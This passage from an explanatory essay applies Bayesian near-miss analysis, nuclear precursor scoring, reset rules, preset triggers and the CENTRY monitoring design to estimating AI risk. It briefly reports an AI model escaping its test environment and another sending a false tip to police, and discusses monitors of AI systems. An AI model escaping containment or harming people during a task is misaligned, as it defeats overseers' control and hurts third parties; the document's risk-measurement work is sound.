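Take another invented system, for which the analyst expects about four near misses a year and thinks one in 1,000 would escalate. The prior for the near-miss rate has a shape of 2 and a weight of half a year, so the estimate starts at 4 × 0.001, or 0.4 percent a year. In the first year the company records 12 near misses and no catastrophe:

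(2 + 12) / (0.5 + 1) = 9.3 near misses a year

9.3 × 0.001 = 0.93 percent

Now suppose staff report only 30 percent of near misses. A year of such reports is worth 0.3 years of complete ones, so the weight grows by 0.3 instead of 1:

(2 + 12) / (0.5 + 0.3) = 17.5 near misses a year

17.5 × 0.001 = 1.75 percent

An analyst who counted only catastrophes would have lowered the estimate slightly after the same year.

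The estimated chance that a near miss escalates into a catastrophe still rests on judgment. After the update with full reporting, the 90 percent range for the near-miss rate runs from 5.6 to 13.8 a year, a factor of about 2.5. If the chance of escalation could be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 100, that range alone makes the estimated risk of catastrophe uncertain by a factor of 100. The 12 near misses barely narrow the range, because even if the chance were one in 100, there would be an 89 percent chance that none of them escalated. By the rule of three, showing that the chance is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 near misses without a catastrophe, or about 320 years at the updated rate.

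The escalation rate must also cover the same kinds of events as the near-miss count. If the company starts recording trivial faults as near misses and the count rises tenfold, the average near miss becomes less likely to escalate. An analyst who still assumes that one in 1,000 escalates would overstate the risk by up to a factor of ten.

### Scoring each near miss separately

American reactor operators must report many equipment failures and unplanned shutdowns to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1979, on the recommendation of Harold Lewis's review of the WASH-1400 reactor study, the NRC set up a program to search these reports for precursors to core damage. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains that the staff use a risk model of the plant concerned to calculate how close each event came to core damage, rather than applying the same chance of escalation to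 every event.

If an accident sequence began, for example because the plant lost outside power, analysts calculate the probability of core damage given everything that went wrong. If equipment was out of order but nothing else happened, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

An invented case shows how the second calculation works. A backup generator is broken for 90 days at a plant that loses outside power once in 20 years, so the chance of a power loss in that period is about 1.2 percent. Without the generator, a power loss would lead to core damage once in 1,000 times, compared with once in 100,000 when the generator works. The fault therefore raised the probability of core damage by about 12 in a million.

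The NRC calls an event a precursor if this figure is at least one in a million, important if it is at least one in 10,000, and significant if it is at least one in 1,000. Some plants have a higher precursor threshold for events that begin an accident sequence, which keeps routine shutdowns out of the count.

In 2024 the NRC received 165 reports, analyzed 24 events and found ten precursors, according to *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). Inspectors found one of the ten without a report from the operator. The count depends on detailed rules. A loss of outside power at South Texas counted with a score of four in a million, while a transformer fire and shutdown at Waterford scored six in a million and didn't count because that plant's threshold was 18 in a million. One generator failure at Susquehanna counted twice because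 it affected two reactors.

The scores are more informative than the count. The NRC found 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period of the program, and an earlier NRC report had counted 138 in a decade. But two of the 74, both losses of outside power, made up about 65 percent of the total risk, so each of them carried, on average, as much risk as about 67 of the others.

Hunter found no statistically significant increase in precursors and takes this as evidence that the industry's safety programs are working. That evidence is rather weak, because one additional important precursor would have raised the decade's total risk by about a third. The total can therefore move a lot by chance, which makes a real change hard to detect. Emergency generator failures produced 16 precursors in the last three years, tying the program's record, yet the ten-year test showed no significant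 trend in them either.

An analyst could score an AI incident in the same way, for example by estimating how likely it was that people would be seriously hurt, given that OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment in July 2026. The NRC can make such estimates because it already has a detailed model of each plant. For AI, somebody would first have to build the model, and experts would supply most of its probabilities.

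### Reactor accidents after Fukushima

When catastrophes do occur, as they have at nuclear reactors, their observed rate can be used to update the estimate. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events in roughly 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, depending on whether the three reactors that melted down at Fukushima in 2011 are treated as one event or three. The observed rate is therefore between one in 5,000 and one in 2,000 per reactor-year.

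Suppose an analyst started with WASH-1400's figure of one in 17,000, using a shape of 0.5 and a weight of 8,500 reactor-years. After 15,000 reactor-years, the gamma formula gives one in 6,700 if Fukushima counts as one event and one in 4,300 if it counts as three. Both counts are valid, and three is the natural choice for estimating the chance that a given reactor melts down. But the tsunami hit all three reactors at once, so their meltdowns are much weaker evidence than three separate accidents would be.

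*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) made a broader estimate from 174 nuclear accidents since 1946, measured by cost. Accidents costing more than $20 million had become rarer since the 1970s, and markedly so after Chernobyl. By 2015 the rate was 0.002 to 0.003 per plant per year, or about one a year worldwide. From the spread of past costs, the study estimated a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as expensive as Fukushima within 50 years, as Chernobyl within 27 years, and as Three Mile Island within ten.

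A 50 percent chance of an accident as expensive as Fukushima in 50 years is a yearly rate of about 1.4 percent (ln 2 ÷ 50). With one costly accident a year, roughly one in 70 would be that expensive. This calculation has the same form as the near-miss calculation, except that the chance of escalation comes from a curve fitted to past costs. There are very few accidents at the top of that curve. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60 percent of all the damage in the database, so it multiplied the total by about 2.5.

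A more basic objection to all these figures is that they count unlike events together. Three Mile Island began with a stuck valve, Chernobyl with a badly run test on a Soviet design, and Fukushima with an earthquake and tsunami. The owner of a modern reactor far from the sea can argue that none of these accidents applies to it. Sorting accidents by official severity doesn't make them much more alike. According to *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Fukushima would need a rating of 10 or 11 for the international scale to match the damage, but the scale stops at 7.

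If the objection is taken too far, every owner is left with an empty record. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) notes that reactors now in operation have never suffered core damage, so their owners have to calculate its frequency from models and data on smaller failures. Pooling is easier to defend for those smaller failures because generators, for example, break down often and in similar ways at different plants. Each owner can then use the plant's own model to work out what a breakdown would mean there.

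*Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* points out that such models treat the events that start accidents as independent of the state of the plant's protections. This assumption matters even more for AI, because attackers don't act independently of the protections. Suppose a shop's payment check is off 1 percent of the time and fraudsters make ten attempts a year. If they strike at random, an attempt meets no check about once in ten years. If they time half their attempts for when the check is off, about five attempts a year meet no check.

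### Matching each signal to a factor

Touzet and colleagues call for developers to update risk models with new evaluations, incidents and red-team results (findings from people hired to attack the system). These types of data are relevant to different factors in the model, and using one for the wrong factor can make the estimate less accurate than ignoring the data would.

| Monitoring data | What it should update | Easy mistake |
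|---|---|---|
| Blocked requests and closed accounts | Number of attackers and attempts | Assuming that more attempts means a higher success rate |
| Red-team results, and real attempts that got past a safeguard | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Treating hired experts as typical attackers |
| Time taken to notice and stop a fault | Chance that a failure becomes harm | Relying on drills that the staff expected |
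| Claims, repair bills and exposed records | Damage per success | Leaving out cases that are still open |
| Test scores of a new version | Chance of success, before the version has its own record | Giving the old version's record full weight |
| An event that fits no scenario | The list of scenarios | Filing it under the nearest existing one |

In the invented cyber scenario, AI raised expected harm to $28 million a year, based on 780 attempts, a 3 percent success rate, and $1.2 million in harm per success. If logs show twice as many attempts and nothing else has changed, the estimate doubles to $56 million. But if the extra 780 attempts come from beginners who succeed only 0.5 percent of the time, the estimate rises to $33 million. The analyst therefore needs to know who is making the attempts as well as how many there are.

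*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) shows that, under its assumptions, the chance that a failure becomes harm equals the chance that an automated system carries out a faulty output. This is useful for monitoring because a company can count how many faulty outputs its staff or software stopped. One of these assumptions is that every faulty output does harm once the system acts on it, so an estimate based on this count will be too high where many such actions are harmless.

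Their main example also shows how easy it is to infer too much from one disaster. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed software with a configuration error that reactivated old code, and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah treat this loss as the expected loss, using a 90 percent chance that a failure causes harm and a maximum exposure of $500 million. They conclude that each software installation had about a 98 percent chance of failing.

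But an analyst can't infer the average loss across all installations from one actual loss. If Knight had made 99 similar installations without trouble, the failure rate would be closer to 1 percent than to 98 percent. The disaster is good evidence that such a failure could cost $440 million and that 45 minutes was too slow a response. To estimate how often failures happen, an analyst would also need to count the installations that went well.

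### Allowing for growth in use

A yearly rate is misleading if use is growing. The simplest correction is to measure the weight in uses instead of years. Suppose the system with 12 near misses started with a prior of four per million sessions, with a shape of 2 and a weight of half a million sessions. The company had planned for a million sessions in the first year, but customers ran 3 million:

(2 + 12) / (0.5 + 3) = 4 near misses per million sessions

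The estimated risk per session hasn't changed, but the yearly risk has risen because more sessions mean more chances for a near miss to escalate. If the company expects 6 million sessions next year, it should expect 24 near misses, and the catastrophe rate rises from the original 0.4 percent to 2.4 percent a year. If its limit is 1 percent a year, the company could have calculated at the start that it would reach that limit at 2.5 million sessions a year, even if the model never got worse.

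An agent that can move money can do more harm in an hour than a chatbot that answers questions, so the two need separate records. If customers switch from the chatbot to the agent, a combined rate of harm will rise even if neither product has changed.

Some risks don't depend on the number of sessions. The chance that thieves steal the model's weights depends more on how long the weights exist and how well the company guards them. The risk from a flaw that every copy shares may depend on the number of model versions. Dividing such risks by a rapidly growing number of sessions would make them appear to shrink.

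### When to reset the record

The old record is usually still relevant after a new model is installed, but less so. One solution is to keep only a fraction of the old record's weight. After its first year, the system with 12 near misses has a shape of 14 and a weight of 1.5 years. Suppose the company then installs a new model. Multiplying both numbers by one fifth leaves the mean at 9.3 near misses a year but lets new data move it faster. The table gives the estimated near misses per year three months later for two possible outcomes.

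| Treatment of the old record | Eight near misses in three months | None in three months |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all of it | 12.6 | 8.0 |
| Keep one fifth | 19.6 | 5.1 |
| Discard it and return to the original prior | 13.3 | 2.7 |

Eight near misses in three months is a rate of 32 a year, but an analyst who keeps the whole record will be slow to raise the estimate toward that rate. Discarding the record is hardly better, because it returns the analyst to the original prior, which was too optimistic. The estimate would also fall from 9.3 to 4 on the day of the change, before the new model had done anything, so a company could improve its apparent safety just by releasing a new version.

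Choosing the fraction takes judgment, so the company should do it before seeing the new data. It should give less weight to the parts of the record affected by what has changed. A more capable model makes past success rates unreliable, but the old data on how many people attempt misuse may still be useful. A new safeguard changes the chance that an attempt succeeds or a near miss escalates. The company should not count the safeguard's promised effect until tests or real attempts have shown it.

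A clean record should quickly count for less when a model gains new abilities, but a bad record should keep its weight after a repair until there is evidence that the repair worked. This makes the risk estimate somewhat too high on average, which is reasonable where the harm is irreversible but wasteful for ordinary refunds.

Developers also make many small updates. Resetting the record after each one would keep it from growing, but after 20 updates without a reset, the early data may describe a quite different model. A company can avoid both problems by resetting the record only when a chosen test score has moved by a fixed amount since the record began.

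A risk estimate can need a reset even when the model hasn't changed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that new attack methods and better scaffolding (software that helps a model plan and use tools) can make existing safeguards inadequate.

### Fixing triggers in advance

A company can convert its risk limit into a number of near misses before it sees the data. If it waits for the data before deciding what would count as alarming, it can always find a reason to carry on. If the limit is 1 percent a year and each near miss has a one in 1,000 chance of escalating, the near-miss rate must stay below ten a year. After one year with k reported near misses, the estimated rate is (2 + k) / 1.5. This reaches ten when k is 13, so 13 reports is the trigger. If staff report only 30 percent of near misses, the trigger falls to six.

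Before adopting a trigger, the company should check how often it would go off. The chances below assume complete reporting and near misses that occur independently.

| Trigger | If the true rate is 4 a year | If it is 10 a year | If it is 20 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 near misses in a year | 5% | 78% | over 99% |
| 13 near misses in a year | 0.03% | 21% | 96% |

A trigger of 13 almost never gives a false alarm, but it misses the problem about four years out of five if the system is exactly at the limit. A trigger of eight is much better at detecting the problem but gives a false alarm about once every 20 years. The company could use both, investigating at eight near misses and restricting the system at 13. It should act as soon as the count reaches either trigger, without waiting for the year to end.

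One or two events can account for most of the risk, as the two important precursors did at American reactors. The company therefore needs a trigger for a single serious event as well as triggers based on counts. For example, it could act on any near miss with an estimated chance of escalation above one in 100. If the company receives no reports for a long time, it should check its reporting system.

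Each trigger needs a response. Stelling and colleagues recommend if-then pairs, in which a sign of higher risk requires a measured improvement in safeguards. For the refund agent, the rule might be that if attempted frauds double, the payment check must stop 99 percent of them in fresh tests, or the agent loses its power to issue refunds. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies instead use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often leave it unclear who makes the final decision.

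### Updating after every interaction

The methods described so far update an estimate a few times a year. *CENTRY*, published in November 2026, proposes updating it after every interaction. A monitoring program observes what an AI system receives and does, without seeing its internal workings, and predicts what it will do next. The program infers three hidden levels of risk from the pattern of behavior, one each for the system's data, its hardware and the model. It converts each level to a rating between 0 and 1 and compares the rating with a threshold. If a rating exceeds its threshold, the program changes the system's configuration, for instance by cutting off a source of data.

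The paper works through an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. The program expects a cautious answer 96 percent of the time and a confident answer without sources 4 percent of the time. Asked about combining two drugs, the assistant replies that no special monitoring is needed. The program measures its surprise as the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to that type of answer:

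surprise = −ln 0.04 = 3.2

This exceeds the chosen threshold of 2.5, so the program flags the answer for investigation. Separately, it estimates the hidden data-risk variable at 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The data-risk rating is the probability that this variable is above zero, and it comes to 0.977. The hardware and model ratings are 0.011 and 0.036. The program therefore blocks a poorly documented source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer.

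*CENTRY* distinguishes surprise from risk, since an unexpected answer may be harmless and a harmful one may be routine. Also, if 4 percent of answers are unusual even in normal operation, 10,000 answers a day would produce 400 flags.

A rating of 0.977 does not mean a 97.7 percent chance of harm, and someone would have to calibrate the scale against real outcomes before comparing a rating with a limit on deaths or losses. In the example, the forecast for the data rating falls to 0.02 after the intervention, but the program calculates that forecast from an assumed equation for how well the intervention works, before observing another answer.

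All the numbers in the example are invented, and nobody has yet tested the framework on a large AI system or a benchmark. The paper's many mathematical guarantees hold only under conditions such as well-calibrated estimates and effective interventions. One guarantee is that the effect of a bad prior shrinks over time. If the model of how risk changes is stable enough, the gap between two estimates that start from different priors shrinks by a constant factor at each step. With a factor of 0.9, about 12 percent of the gap remains after 20 steps. Under the same condition, old evidence also loses influence, which helps if the system keeps changing but discards useful data if it doesn't.

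The paper also proposes a sensible test in which researchers would deliberately degrade one part of a system, such as its data, and check whether the matching rating rises while the others don't change. Until someone runs this test, CENTRY is only a design for a monitoring system, and its ratings shouldn't replace counts of attempts, failures and losses.

### How updating goes wrong

It is easy to mistake silence for safety. Suppose the company that expected four near misses a year receives no reports at all. The simple formula cuts the estimate from 0.4 to 0.13 percent. But suppose there was also a 20 percent chance from the start that the reporting system didn't work. With a working system, the prior gives only an 11 percent chance of a year without reports, while a broken one guarantees it. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the system is broken is now

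0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.11) = 69 percent

If the company allows for this, the estimate falls only to 0.32 percent. The company can find out which explanation is right by planting harmless test incidents and seeing whether anyone reports them. It should also allow for delays in noticing incidents. Anthropic took about two months to notice that its model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, so a report on that model for August 2026 would have shown no incidents.

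Explaining away surprises does similar damage, even when the explanations are true. For example, a contractor may have left a connection open, a customer may have misused a setting, or an engineer may have already fixed the bug. If the company removes nine of the 12 near misses from its record for such reasons, the estimate becomes (2 + 3) / 1.5, or 3.3 a year. A year with three times as many near misses as expected has then *lowered* the estimated risk. Finding a bug is evidence that there are others, even after that one is fixed. The company should therefore keep the event in the record, and it can estimate the effect of the repair separately.

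*CENTRY* stores its own explanation of an event as provisional and uses it for training only after later evidence supports it. Human investigators could do the same, so that they don't treat the first plausible cause as an established fact in the next risk assessment.

An analyst can also update every number correctly and still miss the largest change if it comes from a danger that isn't in the model. One check is to record how many near misses fit none of the listed scenarios. If three out of 12 fit none, the list may fail to cover about a quarter of near misses, although with so few events the true share could be anywhere from 5 to 57 percent. This share doesn't measure severity, and the uncovered near misses could represent most of the risk. The NRC's annual review addresses a similar question, and in the 2024 report Hunter states that no new ways for components to fail had appeared.

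Incidents elsewhere can suggest scenarios that a company would not find in its own logs. *RiskLens* adds new incident reports to its collection every month and uses the most relevant ones to write scenarios for a given product. The collection grew from 346 incidents in October 2024 to 2,034 by June 2026. When 21 people tried the tool, they pointed out considerations its designers had left out, such as vulnerable groups and existing safeguards, and the designers added 13 new categories. A language model preferred the incidents *RiskLens* chose to those chosen by a generic system in 86 percent of comparisons, which is evidence that the incidents are relevant but does not show how likely the scenarios are.

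Few companies have committed to this kind of revision. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria in 2025. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. For risk treatment, which includes continuous monitoring and comparing the results with fixed thresholds, the median was 21 percent. Most companies scored near zero on finding previously unknown risks, because their frameworks list categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons but describe no process for detecting dangers outside them. Monitoring can therefore change the estimates for the listed categories, but the frameworks provide no set way to add a new category based on what it finds.

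The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. Better commitments are feasible, since a company that adopted its peers' strongest practice on each criterion would score 54 percent.
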